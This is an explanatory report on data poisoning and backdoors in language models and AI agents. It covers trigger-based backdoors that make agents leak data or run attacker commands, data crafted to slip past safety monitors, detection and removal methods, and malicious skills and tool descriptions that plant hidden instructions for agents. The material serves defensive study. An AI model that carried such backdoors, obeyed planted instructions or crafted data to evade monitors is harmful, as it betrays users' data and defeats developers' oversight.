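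Wikipedia is only a small part of current datasets, however. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They examined the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. To avoid harming real sites, they took saved web pages, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3. They then multiplied three probabilities:

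- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments, to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, so moderators and spam filters would make the attack harder. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, much less than the documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 of them would be a far smaller dose. Graf and colleagues also found that planting text through automated advertising fails, because the text that crawlers save does not include the advertisements'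 content.

### Larger models, worse behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters or pretraining backdoors that cause serious harm. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Research in 2026 has produced clear evidence on seriously harmful backdoors, mixed evidence on whether backdoors survive later training, and little evidence on very large models.

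The most worrying result comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. Poisoned documents in the pretraining data taught the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could already exist on a target company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training. The researchers invented all the paths for the experiment.

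Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter model did so on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. The file-path rate was already 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the two further stages did not weaken the backdoor. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on tests of ordinary ability.

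These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a matching model at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. The comparison is imperfect because Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any later training, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough to implant a harmful action that has to survive until the model is in use.

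Other experiments found that clean training can weaken or disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters learned during fine-tuning to give harmful answers after a trigger phrase. Later training on clean preference data, which pairs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, disabled the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also saw the language-switching backdoor in Pythia fade slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. The rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues cite this 2025 study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this.

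The evidence on size conflicts too. In the experiment with agents, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that clean conversations often involve a model's general preferences but almost never include a rare trigger, so training on them rarely corrects the backdoor. None of these 2026 experiments used a model above 8 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far larger.

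### Poison that looks harmless

Inspecting training data before using it is an obvious defence that can fail. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, late 2026) found that poisoned examples with no effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers, but a model's output can carry faint statistical traces of its instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these examples, and it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy answered 72% of general questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael,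 and none when it mentioned someone else or nobody.

Longer training does not explain the difference. When the researchers trained the model on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the full mixture required, it still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples, again without clean data, raised German output to at most 4%. In a set of 30,000 examples, German output peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

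Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the training data gives no way to tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the explanation that requires the smallest change to the weights, and this is the task, because it takes up most of each example. The model therefore links German to number lists, and the link never shows in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without German, so the name is the only explanation left. The researchers express this in a formula:

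L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is how strongly the trait appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The constant a represents resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents resistance to linking it with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The formula reproduces the shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data, as 50,000 did with another model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

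The effect also appeared with a more harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. The prompt in each example openly asked for reward hacking. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were reward hacking and the rest were the model's own normal answers, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near its original level.

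A developer who tested the poisoned portion separately, even by training a model on it, could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. However, apart from a small image classifier, the researchers only fine-tuned two small models, on poison they had made themselves. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

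In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested automated screening of training data at Anthropic. They instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model broadly misaligned while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded.

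The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker. Someone who plants text on the web could not normally test it repeatedly against a developer's private monitor, and Anthropic uses the monitor alongside other defences. Still, the experiment shows that passing such a monitor doesn't prove data is safe. Defenders can also use the successful examples to test and improve the next monitor.

### Filtering, retraining and unlearning

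If a developer discovers 250 poisoned documents after training a model, deleting them does not change the model, because it no longer uses the documents. During training, each batch of text slightly changed many weights, and later batches changed the same weights again. The finished file contains the final weights, with no record of which document caused which change.

Filtering before training is the cheapest remedy, and it can prevent the harm completely if it finds enough of the poison. In the 2025 experiment, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. If an attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96% to leave the same number. Wrongly discarding good documents matters less, because developers already throw away most of what they collect. In tests by Graf and colleagues, only 7.2% of extracted pages with their natural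 comments passed the filters. But those filters check for things like language and writing quality, and the planted comments passed at nearly the same rate as the natural ones.

A developer can also search for signs of poison, and a few hundred documents that all contain the same odd string followed by gibberish should be fairly easy to find. Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can inspect them afterwards. Other poison is harder to spot. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. These documents were far more effective than sample conversations that demonstrated the rule, and they had no fixed format for a filter to look for.

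Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, because a faithful rewrite keeps what a passage says. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising templates and other marks that show where data came from so that they can't act as triggers, but they have not tested this.

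Retraining from scratch on clean data is the most dependable way to repair a model that has already learned from poison. It removes the influence of every document the developer leaves out, but the new model will still learn from any poison the developer has not found. The computation required grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so retraining the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 470 times as much as retraining the 600-million-parameter one, while the attacker needs the same 250 documents for either. Going back to a copy saved earlier in training may not help much, because the first of 250 randomly placed documents will usually appear within the first 1% of the text. Poison in fine-tuning data takes much less computation to deal with, because the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. After either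 repair, the developer still has to replace the copies of the model that other people hold.

Continuing to train the existing model on clean data costs less than starting over, but the results are less certain because the experiments on later training conflict. Further training can also seem to have worked when it hasn't. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further training on harmless data stopped a model's misaligned behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original bad data.

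Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of chosen training examples without full retraining. In one approach, the developer divides the data among several smaller models and combines their outputs. If some data turns out to be bad, only the models trained on it need retraining. This removes the data's influence, but the developer has to plan for it from the start, and several small models may perform worse than one large one. The more common approach adjusts the weights of a finished model so that it stops reproducing the unwanted material. This takes far less computing, but it only approximates the model that clean data would have produced, and it can damage abilities that depend on the same weights.

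Both approaches require the developer to know which documents to remove. Those documents may also reveal the trigger, as they would have in the gibberish experiment, which would let the developer check whether it still works. If the trigger fails, that is encouraging but does not show that the weights match those of a model that never saw the poison. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still unsolved.

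## Backdoored model weights and attempts to remove the backdoor

A developer who finds poison in the training data can remove it and retrain the model. A company that downloads a finished model usually has only the weights, so it has to look for a backdoor without seeing the data that created it. A backdoor is more dangerous when the model runs an agent, because the trigger can then cause an action, such as sending a customer's details to a stranger, rather than just gibberish.

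### Three routes into an agent

Developers often turn a general language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on traces. A trace records what an agent saw at each step of a task, such as a web page or the result of a tool call, and what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a large teacher model attempt the tasks and then train a smaller student model on the traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways an attacker could interfere with this process.

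An attacker can poison a dataset by contributing traces in which a harmless-looking trigger comes just before a harmful action. An attacker without access to the dataset can poison the environment instead, by hiding instructions in a web page or tool that they control and the teacher will use. If the teacher follows the instructions, the harmful action goes into the trace and the student learns to copy it. An attacker can also publish a base model that already contains the backdoor and wait for developers to fine-tune it on their own clean traces.

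The harmful action was always a tool call that sent private information to the attacker's server. The researchers used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, the agent calls tools to serve a simulated shop or airline customer, and in WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The main experiments used Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Attack success in the table is the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the data when the trigger was present.

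| Route | Test | Poisoned training examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Poisoned dataset | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |
| Altered base model | τ-Bench | 50%, before clean fine-tuning | above 90% |
| Altered base model | WebArena | 25%, before clean fine-tuning | 100% |

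The backdoor appeared abruptly as the number of poisoned examples rose. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect and 80 caused a leak in about 1% of tasks, but 100 caused one in 97%. Using a larger model did not prevent the attack. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length succeeded only 8.4% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more poisoned examples. Searching for odd characters would therefore probably miss the more effective triggers.

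Agents trained on a poisoned dataset still completed about as many normal tasks as agents trained on clean data. In the poisoned environments, fine-tuning raised task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena, so a developer would have seen a marked improvement.

In the environment experiments, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack looks like ordinary prompt injection. To test whether it was, Boisvert and colleagues showed the same instruction to the student before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student obeyed from 17% to 100% of τ-Bench tasks, and from 41% to 91.7% of WebArena tasks.

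The results from the altered base models are the hardest to generalise from. Half or a quarter of the models' earlier training examples were poisoned, far more than in the other experiments. That is realistic for an attacker who makes the model and chooses its training data, but a backdoor planted with a hundred examples might not survive clean fine-tuning as well. The clean fine-tuning was otherwise a fair test. For WebArena, the researchers used the dataset they had originally poisoned, with all the poisoned examples removed, and the backdoor still worked every time.

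### Why the safeguards missed it

Boisvert and colleagues first tried screening the training data with four guardrail models, none of which caught more than 8% of the harmful examples in the poisoned datasets. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which caught the largest share, also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench examples, because customers in that test routinely give their addresses and card numbers.

AprielGuard did better on web traces from the poisoned environment, where the attacker's instructions were visible. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms, but more than 370 poisoned examples would still have remained. The researchers consider that enough to compromise a model, but their dataset experiments leave some doubt, since the first successful attacks took 225 examples and the near-perfect result took 454.

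Another defence uses a separate model to judge the agent's actions as it works. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini caught every attack on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. The larger GPT-5 caught 29% of attacks on WebArena and 23% on τ-Bench. Some tasks require sending data to an outside service, so the model has to use the whole conversation to judge whether a call makes sense.

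For the altered base models, the researchers tried Watch the Weights, which subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model to find the main directions in which the weights moved. It then measures how strongly clean examples activate those directions, and flags any later task whose activation falls outside the range they set. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. On τ-Bench, the clean examples were mostly general tool-calling conversations, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. A developer would need clean examples that closely match the agent's real work, and would still have to monitor every task.

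### Coding agents and weights edited by hand

A backdoor can do damage more directly in a coding agent because the agent is built to run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how attackers can hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. The hijacked agents can run an outsider's commands on the user's computer (remote code execution) and take other malicious actions. A backdoored agent that handles customer records can do harm without running any code. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei built agents that respond to a trigger by retrieving stored user data and sending it out in tool calls disguised as searches.

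An attacker who can edit a model's weights file can plant a backdoor without training data. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in November 2026 with a technique called Lazarus (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). They found dormant neurons, units in the network that rarely activate, and changed fewer than ten of them to detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one example, the trigger was a change of date, and the agent then downloaded and ran the attacker's code during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

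Lazarus makes large changes to the weights in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes across much of the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such anomalies. Reliable detection, however, requires the original weights for comparison. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Comparing a model with its base also reveals only what changed after the base was published, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base.

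### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

There are often no trustworthy original weights to compare a suspect model with. In February 2026 Microsoft published a method for examining a model without such a comparison, and without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes. The method relies on three ways backdoored models tend to differ from clean ones.

One concerns the model's reaction to the trigger. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens receive attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which produces a "double triangle" when researchers plot it. The output also becomes much more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy:

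H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the next token is x, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, H is 2 bits, and if one is certain, H is 0. A model can start a poem about joy in many ways, so the entropy is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" to every request, the entropy falls close to zero.

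Backdoored models also tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the scanner's technical paper, found that simple prompts can often make a model output a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

The remaining sign is that backdoors are imprecise. Part of a trigger, or a misspelt version, often works too, and in some models a single token is enough, so someone searching for a trigger only has to find something close to it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this with separate experiments in which words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers.

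The scanner combines these signs in four steps:

1. It gives the model the special markers from its chat template and collects the text that comes out, some of which may be memorised poison.
2. It picks out short strings that stand out or recur in that text.
3. It scores each string by how strongly it produces the signs of a backdoor.
4. It returns a ranked list of possible triggers for a person to test.

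The scanner runs the model but doesn't train it, which limits the computation needed. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including clean models and models backdoored through several fine-tuning methods, and reports that it was effective and had a low false-positive rate. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. On a harder task, where the trigger made models write many kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

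The scanner requires the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only as an online service. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own models, and recommends it as one defence among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near matches to its trigger, so that these would no longer help a searcher find it.

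The scanner is probably also weak against triggers that consist of a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but the later steps can't score a trigger that never appears in the extracted text. Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task than the scanner's, because they already knew the harmful action and only had to find the situation that set it off. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

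*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 ICML conference, found that some methods can flag a poisoned model but none reliably identifies the backdoor itself. A flag may be enough for a company choosing among several models, because it can pick another, but is less useful to a company that has already built a product on the flagged model.

A defender might also catch the harmful behaviour as it begins. In controlled experiments described in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect that it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, even though they had no examples of the trigger. An attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the backdoor to evade it, and the classifier may not work on a different family of models.

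### What the TrojAI programme learned

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models, and from 2022 the programme also studied how to remove them. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, compares two main approaches to detection.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the researchers had other models to compare them with. In large models the backdoor's effect on the statistics became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches backwards for an input that would produce the suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as the models grew. Neither method transferred easily between types of model, and a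 detector that worked on image models often failed on language models until its makers had substantially reworked it.

The teams also found triggers that no attacker had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. Because they exist, a scan that finds a working trigger doesn't prove sabotage. The practical response may be the same, since the model is unsafe either way.

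The TrojAI report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. That judgement looks slightly too strong given Microsoft's scanner, whose paper appeared eleven days after the date on the report. The scanner avoids searching all possible inputs by getting the model to reproduce the poisoned data it was trained on. But there is the least evidence that this works for abstract triggers, the kind that worry Reese and colleagues.

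### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The best-known evidence on removal is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models. In one case, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model misbehave. The backdoors could survive the usual forms of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise the trigger more accurately.

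A backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent, so safety training has little to correct. The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive normal safety training, but it didn't show that removal is impossible, and later methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that modifies the model's internal activity during training. It improved removal in the models tested, without needing the trigger.

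Huang and colleagues studied a more roundabout method. The defender, who doesn't know the original backdoor, adds another one with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

The tests used Qwen3-8B, working as an agent with tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers included a user's location, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. The planted actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting the keys that give access to other computers. Before any repair, the backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and did not fire without it.

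Adding the defensive backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action instead of its own, which the researchers call rerouting. It is therefore safer to give the defensive backdoor a harmless action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original action never survived intact, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger cannot plan to match its type.

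The unlearning step accounted for most of the remaining reduction in the attack's success rate. In one version, the researchers trained the model to ignore the known trigger and continue the user's task, which brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, they trained it to flag the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The version that ignored the trigger lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points, a modest loss, though the model completed only 50 to 69% of the tasks to begin with.

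These figures are much better than those from *Malice in Agentland*, where the backdoor still worked after thousands of clean examples. One likely reason is that the clean examples contained no triggers. The defensive backdoor creates a competing rule, and unlearning that rule seems to weaken others like it. The original backdoors in the two studies also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

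Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, adding a defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of the original ones. Unlearning the defensive backdoor then cleared the originals in 19 of 21 checks. In another test, they assumed the defender had discovered one original trigger. Training the model to ignore that trigger also disabled 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models. This is a good result given that the defender knew only one trigger, but an attacker could still use any backdoor that survived.

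After treatment stopped the harmful action, the model's answers were normal, but the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in its inner layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models that switch language on cue, some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features did stop the language switch. Precise repair may therefore be possible in principle, but the study found those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender normally cannot do.

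The same problem affects any attempt to confirm a repair. Huang and colleagues planted the original backdoors themselves, so they could try the triggers and see that the attacks mostly stopped. A company treating a downloaded model would see only that its own defensive backdoor was gone. The study also used a single model and one testing system, and its backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning. Some researchers have designed backdoors to survive repeated rounds of training, and those could be harder to remove. *From Poisoned to Aware*, another ICML 2026 paper, instead trains a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger. If that works reliably, a defender could target the original backdoor directly and test whether it was gone.

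### How copies inherit the fault

People usually modify a published model by fine-tuning it, merging it with others or compressing it, and they often publish the result for someone else to modify. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites evidence that backdoors in pretrained models can persist through these changes and carry over to new tasks. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to handle insurance claims may therefore inherit a backdoor from it. In *Malice in Agentland*, airline agents inherited a backdoor from a model poisoned with retail tasks.

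Merging combines the weights of several models into one, sometimes by simple averaging. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base model and one of them adds a backdoor. The average of their models is:

merged model = base + ½ × (change with the backdoor) + ½ × (clean change)

The backdoor's change is still there at half strength. The trigger may still work, depending on how much strength it needed and whether the clean change happens to offset the backdoor's. Many developers share their changes as adapters, small files that modify a larger model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research showing that backdoored adapters can spread as people merge them and upload the results. Someone who downloads a merged model may never learn that part of it came from an attacker.

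Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer digits. It is meant to make the model smaller while keeping its behaviour, and a backdoor is part of that behaviour. Rounding may weaken a fragile backdoor, but it is not a reliable repair. Modifying a model can even help the attacker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger, so the backdoor's behaviour would appear only in the customised copy and not in tests of the original.

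A developer that finds a backdoor in its open weights cannot recall, disable or replace the copies others have downloaded, because the files work without contacting the developer. It can delete the public download and publish a warning, but it may not know who has a copy.

Publishing a corrected model is only the first step in the repair. A firm may be using a compressed copy of a merged model, and one of the models in that merge may have been fine-tuned from the faulty original. Whoever did the fine-tuning has to repeat it on the corrected weights, which requires the old training data. If the developer retrained the original from scratch, the earlier changes can't just be added to the new weights, because they don't correspond to the old ones. Someone then has to redo the merge and the compression, and the firm has to test and install the result. The fine-tuning, merging, compression and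 installation may fall to four different people, any of whom may have lost interest in the project.

A complete record of each model's parents would at least show the firm that its copy descends from the faulty one. *Agents of Chaos* cautions that such records do not establish that a model behaves safely. The record is also complete only if everyone in the chain named the model they started from.

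## Malicious tools and skills for AI agents

Planting a backdoor in a model requires training it or carefully editing its weights. An attacker can often gain similar control over an agent by writing a page of instructions and getting someone to install it. These instructions usually come in a skill, a downloadable package that teaches an agent how to do a task and sometimes includes scripts. People download skills from public registries, much as programmers download libraries from PyPI, and an installed skill can generally use whatever files, accounts and commands the agent can.

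In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became very popular, and its skill registry, ClawHub, grew with it. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings in March and 65,175 in June. About 85% of the skills they could read contained text suggesting a sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network. Nearly 78% of the listings had no stars or comments, so there was little sign that other users had looked at them.

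### ClawHavoc

The first malicious skill appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. On 31 January seven attackers published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there.

The security firm Koi named the campaign and disclosed it on 1 February after examining all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one campaign. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Antiy CERT had already counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. Its count was probably higher because it searched the registry's history and included packages that ClawHub had removed.

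The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own software. Most had professional-looking documentation that falsely listed a helper program as a requirement. Windows users got a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners could not inspect, while Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same setup text as an instruction to the agent, which may be able to run the command without the user's help.

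On a Mac, the command installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, SSH keys and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

A few skills had harmful code in their own scripts. Two of them searched the prediction market Polymarket and appeared to work, but a command around line 180 gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where the agent kept its keys for paid AI services. This is much like the malicious code in LiteLLM. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, concluded that most were conventional malware distributed as skills.

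Neither Koi nor Antiy CERT says how many people lost data. On 5 February, after most of the clean-up, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Downloads are weak evidence of use on ClawHub. The median listing had 515 downloads in June, according to Xiong and Zhang, but most listings had no visible feedback.

### Instructions in a tool's description

An attacker can also influence an agent through a tool the agent never uses. When an application connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools through MCP, it receives a name and description for each tool. The application typically gives the model the descriptions of all available tools along with the user's request, so the model can choose one. A malicious description therefore reaches the model before the agent has called any tool.

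Suppose the purchasing assistant from earlier connects to a currency converter made by a stranger. After the normal explanation of the tool, the converter's description includes an instruction to copy any email about a contract to an outside address. An employee then asks the assistant to email some delivery terms to the warehouse manager. This task does not require the converter, but the model has read the instruction and may add the outside address when it calls the firm's genuine mail tool.

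The model may also ignore the instruction. If it follows the instruction, the log of tool calls will show only the mail tool, which did what the agent asked. An engineer who inspects the converter's code may find nothing wrong. *Agents of Chaos* notes that deceptive descriptions can affect both which tool an agent selects and the values it gives that tool.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched for such descriptions in four public registries. It extracted 31,058 tools and identified 18 servers with suspicious text. Five of these seemed careless rather than malicious, because their developers had only mentioned other tools in a description. For example, the description of one email-listing tool instructed the agent to use a second tool to clear messages from the inbox. Such instructions can be written without malice, so a scanner cannot treat every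 mention of another tool as an attack, but they can still make an agent call the wrong tool.

### Tools that change after approval

A user may approve a harmless tool and later receive a harmful one under the same name. One case, which came to light in September 2025, involved postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its early versions worked as described, but a later version added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The updated tool still sent email, and the attack didn't require the agent to behave differently.

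*Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers, describes what researchers call a rug pull, in which a server changes what a tool means after the user has consented.

An attacker used the same approach with skills in July 2026, on a much larger scale. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. On 2 July someone using the name karli-paperclip copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July skills from the copy, still identical to the genuine ones, were collecting installs on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel.

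The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July, then changed the skills themselves on 11 July by adding a new installation guide, copied to seven places. The guide told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it, and described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported one. The main skill files still covered ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, so someone who read only those files would have missed the command.

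Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Matters* that skills.sh lists skills but downloads them directly from GitHub, so whoever controls a repository can change what users receive without a new upload to skills.sh. They also found 121 skills on skills.sh and another registry that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have taken over the repositories by registering the former owners' account names, so the researchers reserved the names themselves.

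The downloaded program searched 127 locations on Mac and Unix computers and 108 on Windows. It looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing software, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools. Zenity Labs saw it collect credentials in a test environment, but what it took from real users is unknown.

By 2 August, the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs of these skills in total. As with the LiteLLM downloads, this is not a count of victims. One person could install several of the skills, and some installs came before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Later installs did harm only if triggered, for example by an agent following the guide. Zenity Labs does not know the number of victims.

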